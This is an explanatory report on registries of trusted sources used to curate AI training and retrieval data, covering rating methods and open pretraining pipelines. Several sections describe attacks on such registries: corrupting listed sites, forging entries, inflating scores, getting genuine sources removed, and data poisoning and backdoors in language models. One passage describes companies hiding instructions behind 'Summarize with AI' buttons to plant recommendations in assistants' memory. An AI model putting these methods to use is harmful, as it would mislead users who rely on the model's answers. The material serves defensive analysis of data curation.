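# Registries of trusted sources for AI training and retrieval data, and attacks on their curation

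## What is a registry of trusted sources, and how can it be attacked?

A registry of trusted sources is a maintained list of sources, such as websites, journals or datasets, with a judgement of how reliable each one is. Libraries, search companies and journal indexes keep such lists. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also keep or borrow them to help decide what text a model learns from and which web pages it reads when somebody asks it a question. A registry is worth attacking because a person who gets false material into a trusted source, or a false source onto the list, may be able to change what the model tells many people.

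No universal registry exists. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) points out that organisations that rate news sites use different criteria and scales. Anyone who wants a single score therefore has to pick one rater or merge several. However, an earlier comparison of six sets of expert ratings, on which the paper relies, found them highly similar. In health, the Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva was for years the best-known certifier of reliable websites. Cherian alerted a health information forum to its closure in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*. In its own notice, the foundation gave the date as 15 December 2022 and said it was impossible to maintain the service. The remaining registries are separate and varied, so a finding about a journal index may not hold for a list of blocked web addresses.

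### What a registry contains

MedlinePlus, the health site of the US National Library of Medicine, comes close to a working registry of medical websites. It links to federal agencies and, according to the library's *MedlinePlus Tutorial for Librarians and Health Educators*, to selected private organisations such as the American Cancer Society. Staff use written criteria, MedlinePlus' *Guidelines for Links*, to help decide whether to link to each outside site. A site should describe the organisation behind it and list advisers with health expertise. Its information should be accurate and based on science, and its main purpose should be to educate; a site that exists to sell a product or a belief does not qualify. Advertisers must not influence the health content. Most pages should also show when they were last updated or reviewed.

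To apply these entry criteria, staff need to establish identity, such as whether the hospital named on a page really runs the domain, and look at evidence about the content. If the registry also rates the sources it admits, it needs a method for doing so. The registry also needs to review sources repeatedly, because websites change hands, and to have a procedure for removing them, preferably with an appeal. All of this work is called curation. Some registries also keep provenance records, which are records of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards.

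The judgement can take the form of an allowlist, which names the only sources a system may use, or a blocklist, which names sources to exclude and lets in everything else. The difference matters most for a site nobody has examined yet, because a blocklist lets it in and an allowlist keeps it out. OpenAI lets developers attach such lists to a web search, with up to 100 domains (site names such as who.int) per list. A medical example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts an allowlist or a blocklist, but not both in one request.

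A reliability score is a number or grade that indicates how much to trust a source. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, took quality scores from a list that combines several raters' verdicts on each of 11,520 websites into a number between 0 and 1. Even a list that large had no score for 512 of the 1,795 news outlets in the study, so anyone who relies on scores must also decide how to treat unrated sources. A ranking only puts sources in order. It doesn't formally exclude any, but a page in fiftieth place is effectively excluded if the model reads only the first ten.

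### How a language model gets its information

A language model is, at bottom, a calculation of which word is likely to come next, given the words so far. It acquires most of its general knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplies 97% of the documents available for the open training dataset Dolma 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed pages through the steps that lead from such an archive to a training set:

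1. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, saves a copy of each page. The copy is a snapshot: it preserves the page as it stood at that moment, whatever its owner does to it later.
2. An extraction program strips out menus and other clutter and keeps the plain text.
3. Rule-based filters discard pages whose address is on a blocklist, along with pages that are the wrong length, too repetitive or too full of symbols.
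4. A language filter keeps the English pages.
5. A classifier, itself a small trained model, scores the quality of the text, and pages below a threshold for their topic drop out.

These filters remove most pages. When Graf and colleagues planted test text in the comment sections of crawled pages, about 5.5% of the pages where it survived extraction also passed steps three to five. Only the blocklist takes into account where a page comes from. The later filters assess the text itself, so they can miss false claims that are fluently written. A developer can give the source more weight, for instance by adding whole sites from an allowlist or discarding sites with low reputation scores. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists such reputation scoring among the defences at the data-collection stage.

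Retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question. The system searches the web or a database, adds the documents it finds to the question, and has the model write its answer from them (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*). OpenAI's tool lets a model search, open a page, look for a passage in it and then cite it. A source list can restrict which sites the search may return and affect their order.

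Retrieval does not cover every question. Anthropic's model Claude searches when a request concerns recent or changing facts, but by default it answers questions of established science from training. An allowlist on the search tool therefore has no effect on a settled medical question that the model answers from memory. Mistakes are also harder to undo in training than in retrieval. Once curators remove a bad site from a retrieval list, the next search excludes it. But if the site's text was already used in pretraining, it has influenced the model's parameters, and removing that influence may require retraining the model from scratch.

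### An example: 1,000 medical websites

Suppose a health foundation keeps a registry of 1,000 medical websites, with rules similar to those of MedlinePlus. Each entry lists the site's domain name, the organisation that runs it, the evidence staff looked at, a reliability score from 0 to 1 and the date of the last review. A developer trains its model on text from every listed site that scores 0.5 or more, and lets the model search only the 1,000 listed sites. The developer runs its own search index because the list is too long for OpenAI's filter. The system ranks results by multiplying each page's relevance to the question by its site's score.

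A user asks whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a blood thinner. A hospital's page has a relevance of 0.8 and a site score of 0.9, which multiply to 0.72. A health portal with ties to a supplement seller has a page written for this question, with a relevance of 0.9, but its site score is only 0.5, so the product is 0.45. The hospital's page ranks first, and the model warns the user that the combination is dangerous. Somebody who wants the model to say the combination is safe has four ways to make that happen.

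### Four routes of attack

One attack is to corrupt a source that is already on the list. If an attacker alters the hospital's page, it still ranks first at 0.72, and nothing in the registry has changed. The attacker may not have to break in. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes people who buy the lapsed domain of a medical site and fill it with casino content, hoping the old reputation carries over. Google's spam policies also cover hacked pages, advertising that outsiders place on a respected host, and cloaking, in which a site serves one text to search engines and another to human visitors. Cloaking is hard for a registry to catch because a reviewer with an ordinary browser would see the harmless version. Comment sections are the easiest place for an attacker to add text, and Graf and colleagues found them on 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled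 pages they scanned.

These methods exploit the practice of trusting whole domains rather than individual pages. Google generally presumes that a page is as good as the other pages on its site, and OpenAI's filter admits a domain's subdomains along with it. As a result, a registry's approval also covers text that its staff have never read. Some shortcut of this kind is hard to avoid, because a source list is meant to save people from inspecting every page.

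An attacker can also create a fabricated entry by getting the registry to list a source that is invented or that pretends to be another. If the registry admitted a copy of a national heart charity's website with a score of 0.9, a page on it with relevance 0.9 would reach 0.81 and displace the hospital. Much of what MedlinePlus asks for is text that applicants write about themselves, such as a mission statement, a list of advisers, a privacy policy and a review date. These requirements screen out careless applicants, but they stop a forger only if somebody checks that the advisers exist, and curators do not always check. Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board* reports that Scopus, Elsevier's journal index, admitted a law journal with invented editors.

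An attacker can distort the scores without adding a new source. If the supplement seller's portal rises from 0.5 to 0.85, its page reaches 0.765 and overtakes the hospital. The method depends on what the score measures. RAND's *Data Provenance* gives citation counts and institutional affiliation as examples of authority signals, and people can manufacture citations, just as they already buy and automate the web links that search engines count. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, for example by setting up a dozen invented clinics that all recommend the same portal. Microsoft (2026) found a more direct method, in which companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a user's assistant would remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant's memory acts as a private registry that no curator reviews.

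The last attack is to get a genuine source removed. Without the hospital, the portal's page comes first with its original 0.45, and the next round of training also lacks the hospital's text. Registries need complaints to find bad entries. Google, for example, invites reports from users, demotes or removes offending sites, and lets their owners ask for reconsideration. An attacker could abuse such a channel by filing false reports, or by planting spam on the hospital's site for reviewers to find. Removal is arguably the hardest of these attacks to notice afterwards, because every remaining entry is true.

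### Who attacks, and what they want

Security researchers usually sort attackers by what they can reach. Natanzi and Tang's categories include attackers who control outside content that a system may later retrieve, attackers who can influence training data, and insiders with privileged access. For a registry, the insider would be a staff member who can edit a score directly. Attackers with the same access can have different motives, and a curator can learn more about which entries are at risk from motive than from access.

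Spammers and marketers want traffic, and they are often ordinary firms. Over 60 days, Microsoft counted 50 distinct attempts to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses, including some in health and financial services. Fraudsters want money and may have no interest in AI. Some run hijacked journals, which are clones of genuine journals, and charge authors to publish under what looks like a respectable title. Anna Abalkina, who tracks these journals, told Retraction Watch, a news site on scientific misconduct, that she estimates some could earn more than $1 million within several months. Any of their papers that end up in a model's training data are a by-product of the fraud.

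States and political campaigns want to influence what people believe. Graf and colleagues base their attack on propaganda and consider two aims. The first is to reach a model's users by making the model repeat chosen claims or narratives. This is data poisoning, the deliberate placing of material in training or retrieval data to change what a model tells people. The second is to damage the model itself, for instance with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as nonsense in reply to a certain phrase. Activists could have either aim. Some might promote a cause or try to get an opponent's site removed from a registry, and others might want to spoil a model whose maker used their writing without asking.

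### Why a list helps the attacker too

A list of 1,000 sites is easier to guard than the open web. Staff can check every site on it in a year by visiting four each working day, which would be impossible for a web crawl. But the list also shows attackers which sites are worth attacking, and an attacker who succeeds at any one of them benefits from its existing reputation.

Attacks of this kind have already happened in academic publishing. Abalkina told Retraction Watch that hijackers pick journals already covered by Scopus or Web of Science, two large indexes, and prefer niche titles and those in local languages. *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (Abalkina, 2024) reports that at least 67 hijacked journals had entered Scopus since 2013. The damage spreads because lists draw on other lists. Universities and government agencies use Scopus to build their own lists of approved journals,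 and a WHO library of COVID-19 papers, compiled from normally trusted databases, included hundreds of articles from hijacked journals.

Keeping the registry secret would be only a partial remedy, because an attacker who asks enough medical questions can work out much of it from the answers. Yang examined 366,087 citations from 12 AI search models and found that a small number of outlets received a disproportionate share of the news citations. Each provider's models also favoured particular outlets, with Reuters first for OpenAI and the BBC first for Perplexity. OpenAI's tool will also return every address that a model consulted, including those it did not cite.

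## How is a source's reliability rated?

In the supplement example, the hospital's page came first because its site had a score of 0.9 and the portal's site had 0.5. To produce such scores, a registry can have people inspect each site, calculate the scores from the links between sites, or have a language model rate each site. The best-studied ratings are of news sites, so they are an imperfect guide to how well anyone can rate clinics or journals.

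### Ratings by experts

NewsGuard is a US company whose journalists rate news and information sites. It sells the ratings to advertisers, researchers and AI developers, among others. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, divides 100 points among nine criteria:

| What the site must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing seriously false or misleading content | 22 |
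| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
| Correct its errors | 12.5 |
| Keep news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Label advertising | 7.5 |
| Say who is in charge | 5 |
| Name its authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none. It accepts that this makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit impractical when people have to rate thousands of sites. If a criterion does not apply, the site receives the points anyway, so a site without advertising gets the 7.5 points for labelling ads.

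NewsGuard counts sites with 60 points or more as credible, some with exceptions, and calls those below 60 unreliable. A site that fails the two heaviest criteria but passes the other seven scores exactly 60 and so counts as credible. A site that publishes nothing false can still be rated unreliable, with a score of 55, if it never prints corrections, mixes opinion into its news, hides its owner, leaves advertisements unlabelled and names no editor. In practice a site that publishes serious falsehoods will usually fail more than two criteria, since it loses another 12.5 points if it leaves them uncorrected. The score mostly measures how a newsroom works and doesn't estimate the chance that a given statement is true.

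For each rating, a NewsGuard analyst examines the site, looks into its ownership and finances, and drafts an explanation called a Nutrition Label. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the label. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

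As with MedlinePlus's requirements, a forger can invent much of what NewsGuard asks for unless the analyst checks it. A site less than a year old can pass the corrections test without having corrected anything if NewsGuard finds no clear falsehoods.

Reducing the score to a yes or no at 60 also causes problems. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, an audit of the ratings in nine countries from 2019 to 2024, found that a few heavily read sites, such as Breitbart and Bild, score close to 60. When NewsGuard re-rates one of them, a large volume of links can switch category at once. The audit recommends using the full score and stating which snapshot of the ratings a study used. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced a similar change for readers, who now see the exact score instead of a red or green mark.

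Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), another rating service, gives sources high, medium or low credibility. It weighs factual accuracy, bias, and traffic and longevity, according to *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025). A new site with few readers therefore probably starts at a disadvantage, however good it is. Researchers often use MBFC because they can collect its ratings from the web. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024) used labels collected this way for 4,138 sources, but licence terms limited it to 85 scores from NewsGuard.

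When Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep arguing about whether articles may cite an outlet, they settle on a label through discussion and record it in a list of "perennial sources". The labels range from generally reliable, through no consensus, to generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. Of the 553 labels that Burdisso and colleagues took from the list, 298 were in the three negative categories and only 157 were generally reliable, which is unsurprising because the list grows out of disputes. A good source may be missing because nobody ever objected to it. The reasons for each label are public, but open discussion also lets one person pose as several editors.

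### Scores from links

No team of experts can inspect the whole web. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the founders of Google, dealt with this in 1998 by treating a link as a recommendation. Their formula, PageRank, gives more weight to a recommendation from a page that has a high score itself. The score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum (Σ) runs over every page q that links to p. PR(q) is the score of the linking page and L(q) is the number of links on it, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. N is the total number of pages, and the damping factor d is usually 0.85. At that value, PR(p) is the share of time a reader would spend on p if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page. Each score depends on the others, so a program starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they barely change.

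Every page receives the fixed amount (1 − d)/N regardless of who links to it, and spammers can exploit this by creating pages that link to their own site. In a network of five sites, suppose a medical library and the hospital link to each other, while the supplement portal links to two throwaway sites set up by its owner, and both link back. With d at 0.85, the library and the hospital score 0.20 each and the portal scores 0.29, even though only its owner's sites link to it. Link farms do the same on a much larger scale.

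In 2004 Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed a remedy, TrustRank. People first vet a small set of seed pages, and only these seeds receive the fixed amount:

TR(p) = (1 − d) × s(p) + d × Σ TR(q)/L(q)

The term s(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed, and 0 otherwise. All trust therefore starts at a vetted page and shrinks by 15% with each link it crosses. If the library is the only seed, it gets 0.54, the hospital gets 0.46 and the portal's group gets 0.

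The protection works only if trusted sites choose their links carefully. If the library adds one link to the portal, the portal's score rises to 0.36 and the hospital's falls to 0.10, because the portal's group circulates the trust it receives and passes none back. The effect is this large because the library has only two links; a library with hundreds would pass on far less trust through each.

Burdisso and colleagues applied the principle to news and added distrust. They used 103 million articles from Common Crawl's news archive to map the links among 17,057 English-language sites. One of their formulas gives a site s the score

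ρ(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ w(q,s) × ρ(q)

The starting value r(s) is +1 for a site known to be reliable, −1 for one known to be unreliable and 0 for the rest. The weight w(q,s) is the share of q's links that lead to s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far reputation spreads through links. Values of γ below 0.5 worked best, which means that a site's near neighbours matter most. A site gains when reliable sites link to it and loses when unreliable ones do, so an attacker who runs known unreliable sites can damage a genuine source's rating by linking to it.

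To test the formula, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the known labels and predicted them from the rest. They measured success with the F1 score, which reaches 100 only if a method finds every site of a given kind and includes no others. When they left out sources of mixed quality, the formula scored 96 for reliable sites but only 62 for unreliable ones, which are the sites a registry mainly needs to catch.

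Burdisso and colleagues also compared their ranking with NewsGuard's and report a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. In that test, the formula already had reliable or unreliable labels for the sites being compared. Without those labels the correlation was 0.67, still higher than PageRank's 0.54. A new site that nobody links to gets a score of 0. The researchers suggest reading this as "unknown", but in their own classification test they counted any score of 0 or below as unreliable.

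### Language models as raters

Rating sources with a language model costs less than employing a team of journalists and doesn't require a map of the links between sites. Loru and colleagues tested three models from 2024: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They started with 7,715 English-language news domains, half of which NewsGuard rated reliable and half unreliable. They kept the 2,302 whose homepages they could download and had enough text. They gave each model one homepage at a time and asked it to answer "reliable" or "unreliable", without providing a definition or any examples.

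The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard calls unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rated 33% of them unreliable. On 977 sites that MBFC also rates, the models matched its high and low ratings more than 90% of the time. But GPT-4o mini rated 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half.

The models' errors also varied with the sites' political leaning. Loru and colleagues drew 40 sites for each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating, repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the results. All three models rejected right-leaning sites that NewsGuard rated reliable substantially more often than centre or left-leaning sites with the same rating. Because the test treated NewsGuard's ratings as correct, it cannot show whether the models or NewsGuard are biased. But a developer who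 replaced NewsGuard with one of these models would have excluded more right-leaning outlets.

The models may have relied little on the pages' content. When they were given only a site's address, Gemini's F1 score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's only from 0.79 to 0.77. Presumably they were using reputations learned in training. That works for famous outlets, but a model has learned nothing about a new site, and it may give a lapsed domain's new owner the old owner's reputation. When the models gave reasons, they often cited sensationalism for unreliable sites and local news or neutral language for reliable ones, though a forger can easily write in a neutral tone.

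Loru and colleagues then had Gemini and GPT-4o mini rate 71 sites, with tools to read further pages and search the web. Gemini looked at specific articles for 21% of the sites and GPT-4o mini for 33%, and each searched the web for fewer than a quarter of them. Current models are much better at research, so their error rates are probably lower. Even so, a registry should check whether a new model still relies on reputation and tone before letting it decide which sites to include.

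### How far lists agree

The experts agree with one another rather well. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, merged MBFC's ratings with eight other lists and converted them to common scales for accuracy and transparency. Of the 4,767 sites on the merged list, 1,677 also had a NewsGuard rating. The researchers reduced both lists to two categories, with NewsGuard's line at 60, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

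α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If about half the shared sites were unreliable, ratings that matched only by chance would disagree on half of all the shared sites, while an alpha of 0.84 would mean disagreement on about 8%, or some 134 sites. In the comparison mentioned earlier, the six sets of expert ratings were also highly similar.

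That is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary. But a test with two categories ignores differences within each category, so a site with 62 points on one list and 98 on another would count as a match. The comparison also covers only the 1,677 shared sites, which at least two raters had each chosen to rate. This leaves out most obscure sites, where agreement might be lower.

Lists this similar can still lead to different conclusions. Lasser and colleagues tested whether members of the US Congress link to less reliable sources when their tweets appeal to belief rather than evidence. They found this only for Republicans when they used NewsGuard's scores, but for Democrats as well when they used the merged list.

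Agreement among raters also doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Raters look at much the same things, such as corrections, disclosed owners and earlier fact-checks, and they may read one another's verdicts. A forged "About" page that convinces one rater may well convince the next. A registry that admits a site because three raters approve it may therefore have much less than three independent checks.

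### The dispute over who rates

NewsGuard's critics, who since 2024 have included US officials, say it favours the political left. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* documents the dispute. In November 2024 Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused the company of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, later chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), claimed that it had led advertising boycotts against conservative media and seemed to go easy on major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings.

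The evidence on political bias in NewsGuard's ratings is hard to interpret. NewsGuard points out that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. This is a fair defence of the criteria anyone can check, such as whether a site names its owner, but these carry only 37.5 of the 100 points, even counting corrections. The other 62.5 depend on judgements about falsehood, fairness, opinion and headlines, where a rater's politics could matter. In Lasser and colleagues' data, the sources that Republican members of Congress linked to averaged about 88 points, and those that Democrats linked to averaged about 94. Either biased raters or a real difference in the sources could explain that gap. Lasser and colleagues also cite research in which conservative politicians in Britain and Germany shared more accurate sources than US Republicans did, which is some evidence against a general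 bias against conservatives.

In May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026. Its complaint called the demand designed to "burden and bleed" the company (NewsGuard, 2026). The FTC answered that NewsGuard could not show retaliation (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

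The government's legal case is about competition among advertising agencies. The FTC alleges that the six largest colluded on common "brand safety" standards, which cut off advertising money from disfavoured political viewpoints. When Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic, the FTC imposed a condition that it said would prevent such coordination while leaving individual advertisers free to choose where their ads appear. NewsGuard says the condition effectively bars Omnicom from using its ratings. Dentsu, Publicis and WPP settled in April 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported, and Havas later agreed to a similar order. The restrictions cover more than political opinion. The grounds listed in the FTC's *Dentsu Stipulated Order* include adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party, the kind of assessment NewsGuard sells.

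The FTC withdrew its demand for records the day after those settlements. A federal judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. By early October 2026, an appeals panel had questioned its lawyer about that harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

These orders apply to advertising agencies, and AI developers can still buy the ratings, but the orders threaten part of the company's income. A registry that relies on a single commercial rater for its scores needs a plan in case that rater shuts down, as Health On the Net did.

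### Sources that nobody has rated

Raters begin with popular sites. NewsGuard says its *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, including podcasts and television, and the publishers behind at least 95% of online engagement with news. Coverage was much lower among the links that members of Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. Lasser and colleagues found NewsGuard ratings for only 20% to 60% of these links, excluding those to social media and search engines, although the share rose steadily.

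Small, new and non-English sources fare worst. Burdisso and colleagues' software sorts articles into 176 languages, but they tested it only in English, the language of most of the expert labels. According to the audit of NewsGuard, its ratings have been reasonably stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Italy. Even careful criteria can disadvantage some regions. NewsGuard admits that otherwise highly professional outlets lose 5 points if they withhold their journalists' names to protect them from reprisals.

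How a registry treats unrated sites therefore matters as much as its ratings. If it treats them as acceptable, an attacker can avoid a bad score by starting a new site. If it treats them as unreliable, it excludes honest local clinics and newspapers in smaller languages, and the model's data comes mainly from large English-language publishers. A middling default score reduces both problems without solving them. It would be better to record "not yet rated" as a separate status and have a person review the unrated sites that come up most often for users' questions.

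### One score for many pages

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) distinguishes the credibility of a piece of content from that of its source. All the ratings above concern the source. A site with a perfect NewsGuard score can still contain false pages, because it can pass the most heavily weighted criterion despite occasional serious falsehoods if NewsGuard sees no significant risk of readers being seriously misled. An unreliable site may also contain accurate information, such as football results.

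In research on large numbers of links, a site's score is a reasonable substitute for checking each page, because many of the errors average out. Lasser and colleagues used it this way for hundreds of thousands of articles. But a chatbot's answer may rest on a single page. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 pages on the hospital's site contain a serious error. A page picked at random would be fine 98 times out of 100, but retrieval picks the page that best fits the question. If that is one of the 200 bad pages, the site's score of 0.9 does not show that.

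## How do source lists shape what a model is trained on?

In the open pipelines that researchers have documented, sources matter mostly through decisions that nobody calls a registry, such as which sites to crawl and which examples to train a quality filter on. The developer in the supplement example trained its model on every site that scored 0.5 or more, but these pipelines don't select sites that way, and none of the steps described below uses ratings from NewsGuard, MBFC or a similar service. Commercial developers usually keep their decisions about sources secret. The fullest public account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes step by step how the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3, the dataset for its Olmo 3 models.

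### Which sites get crawled

Common Crawl copies only part of the web. Its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. In reply to Stegrell (2023), *Mixture of questions*, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that the crawler collects addresses from links on public pages and from the site maps that owners publish. Each domain then gets a quota of pages, which depends on its rank in the network of links. Nagel gave the same answer to Allison (2024), *URL seeds?*. The full database of candidate addresses is not public, so outsiders cannot see everything the crawler skipped.

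The rank comes from a measure called harmonic centrality. For a domain v it is

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u)

The sum runs over every other domain u, and d(v,u) is the fewest links needed to get between the two. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, and a domain four links away adds a quarter. Common Crawl considers this score harder to manipulate than PageRank, and the arithmetic supports that. A spammer who points 1,000 throwaway domains at a site adds only about 1,000 to its score, while a site within four links of ten million domains scores at least 2.5 million. But a single link from a well-connected site raises the score a great deal, because every domain near the well-connected site is then at most one link farther from the site it links to. According to Common Crawl's blog, search marketers already follow these scores to work out why AI systems recommend certain domains.

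Common Crawl warns that its archives tend to contain too little from highly ranked domains, because its crawler tries not to overload servers and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors what to leave alone. Reliable publishers also seem to opt out more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) looked at news sites that have a robots.txt file and found that 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average and the misinformation sites 0.77. For news, robots.txt therefore acts as a blocklist that removes good text more often than bad, before any quality filter has run.

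### What the blocklists and deduplication remove

Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl archives, which held 252.6 billion documents. They removed 84.6% of the documents with a blocklist of spam and adult addresses, rule-based filters and language filters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), an earlier pipeline that later ones have borrowed from, blocked 4.6 million domains and scored each address by the suspicious words in it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used a blocklist of adult sites when they built FineWeb at the AI company Hugging Face (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Giving dangerous advice about supplements would not in itself put a portal on any of these lists.

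The next step, deduplication, removes copies. In Dolma 3, exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents, and near-copies made up 23% of what was left. The software also cut long passages that recurred across pages. This weakens the simplest attack, in which somebody posts one text on thousands of sites. However, who published a page does not affect which copy is kept. Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled page from a group of near-copies, and FineWeb keeps one at random. If somebody copies the hospital's page and reverses a single sentence, the false version may be kept and the original removed.

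Penedo and colleagues also found that thorough deduplication can harm quality. When they removed duplicates across all 96 of their archives, an archive from 2013 lost 90% of its text. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the remaining tenth, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Text that appears repeatedly on the web seems to be better than average, so FineWeb removes duplicates only within each archive. A page that stays online unchanged for years can therefore enter the dataset dozens of times, which favours long-established sites.

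### Filters that act as registries

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on WebText. Penedo and colleagues describe WebText as a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes. Reddit's voters therefore curated this registry of pages, and a handful of accounts could have got a page onto it. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained to recognise text like WebText, Wikipedia and books, so a page without a link from Reddit could qualify by resembling those sources.

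Current open pipelines still do this, with different examples. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024), a project for comparing training datasets, trained its classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each paired with its highest-voted answer. Ettinger and colleagues used both collections and added two sets of chatbot conversations. The good examples contain no encyclopedia articles or books, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out about DCLM.

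The classifier scores a page by its words and word pairs, so it learns the style of its examples. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that the features that most raise a page's score in DCLM's classifier include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:" and "ELI5", the forum's abbreviation. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples. That classifier gave many well-written, informative texts a 0% chance of being high quality, and it may have learned to associate the news article format with low quality. A hospital's formal leaflet could well score below a chatty forum answer, regardless of which is correct.

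Dolma 3 divides its web pages into 24 topics, uses these scores to split each topic into 20 quality tiers, and repeats pages from the better tiers. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. A false page that reached the top tier would also appear seven times.

Another AI model can also supply the examples used to train a classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Meta's Llama 3 70B graded sample pages for educational value and a classifier learned to imitate the grades, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The model's grades thus took the place of curators' judgments about which pages to keep. The stricter version of the subset kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

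An outsider who slipped a few bad examples in among 200,000 would probably change such a classifier very little, and would do better to write pages in a style it scores highly. The people who choose the example collections have far more power, because they can change the balance between news, reference works and forum posts across billions of pages without naming individual sites.

### How much each source counts

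After filtering, developers decide how much of each collection to use. These are the shares for Olmo 3's pretraining, measured in tokens:

| Collection | Share of available text | Share of final mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87% | 76% |
| Academic PDFs | 10% | 14% |
| Program code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% |
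| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

To find good proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixes and measured how well each predicted the right answers to test questions. They then used regression to estimate which mix would do best, with a limit of about four to seven repeats of any text. Science, mathematics and software gained the most. The proportions therefore reflect how much each collection helps on the tests, which is only loosely related to how trustworthy it is. Wikipedia supplies about one token in 2,400, and the final mix doesn't use all the available Wikipedia text.

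A registry of 1,000 medical sites would be a small part of such a mix. If each site had 5,000 pages of 1,000 tokens, the registry would total 5 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. It could have more influence in midtraining, a shorter second stage that used 100 billion tokens of selected text, because it could make up 5% of that text. Ettinger and colleagues say that valuable but small sources are better saved for this stage. In their midtraining mix, questions and answers derived from Reddit make up 5.9%, almost twice the 3.0% derived from Wikipedia.

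### Training only on named sources

Some developers start from an allowlist instead. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, books, code and encyclopedias. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size. This was a respectable result for small open models, though Llama 2 was already two years old. *Common Corpus* (2025), a French-backed project that obtained its Wikipedia data in partnership with Wikimedia, offers about 2 trillion tokens.

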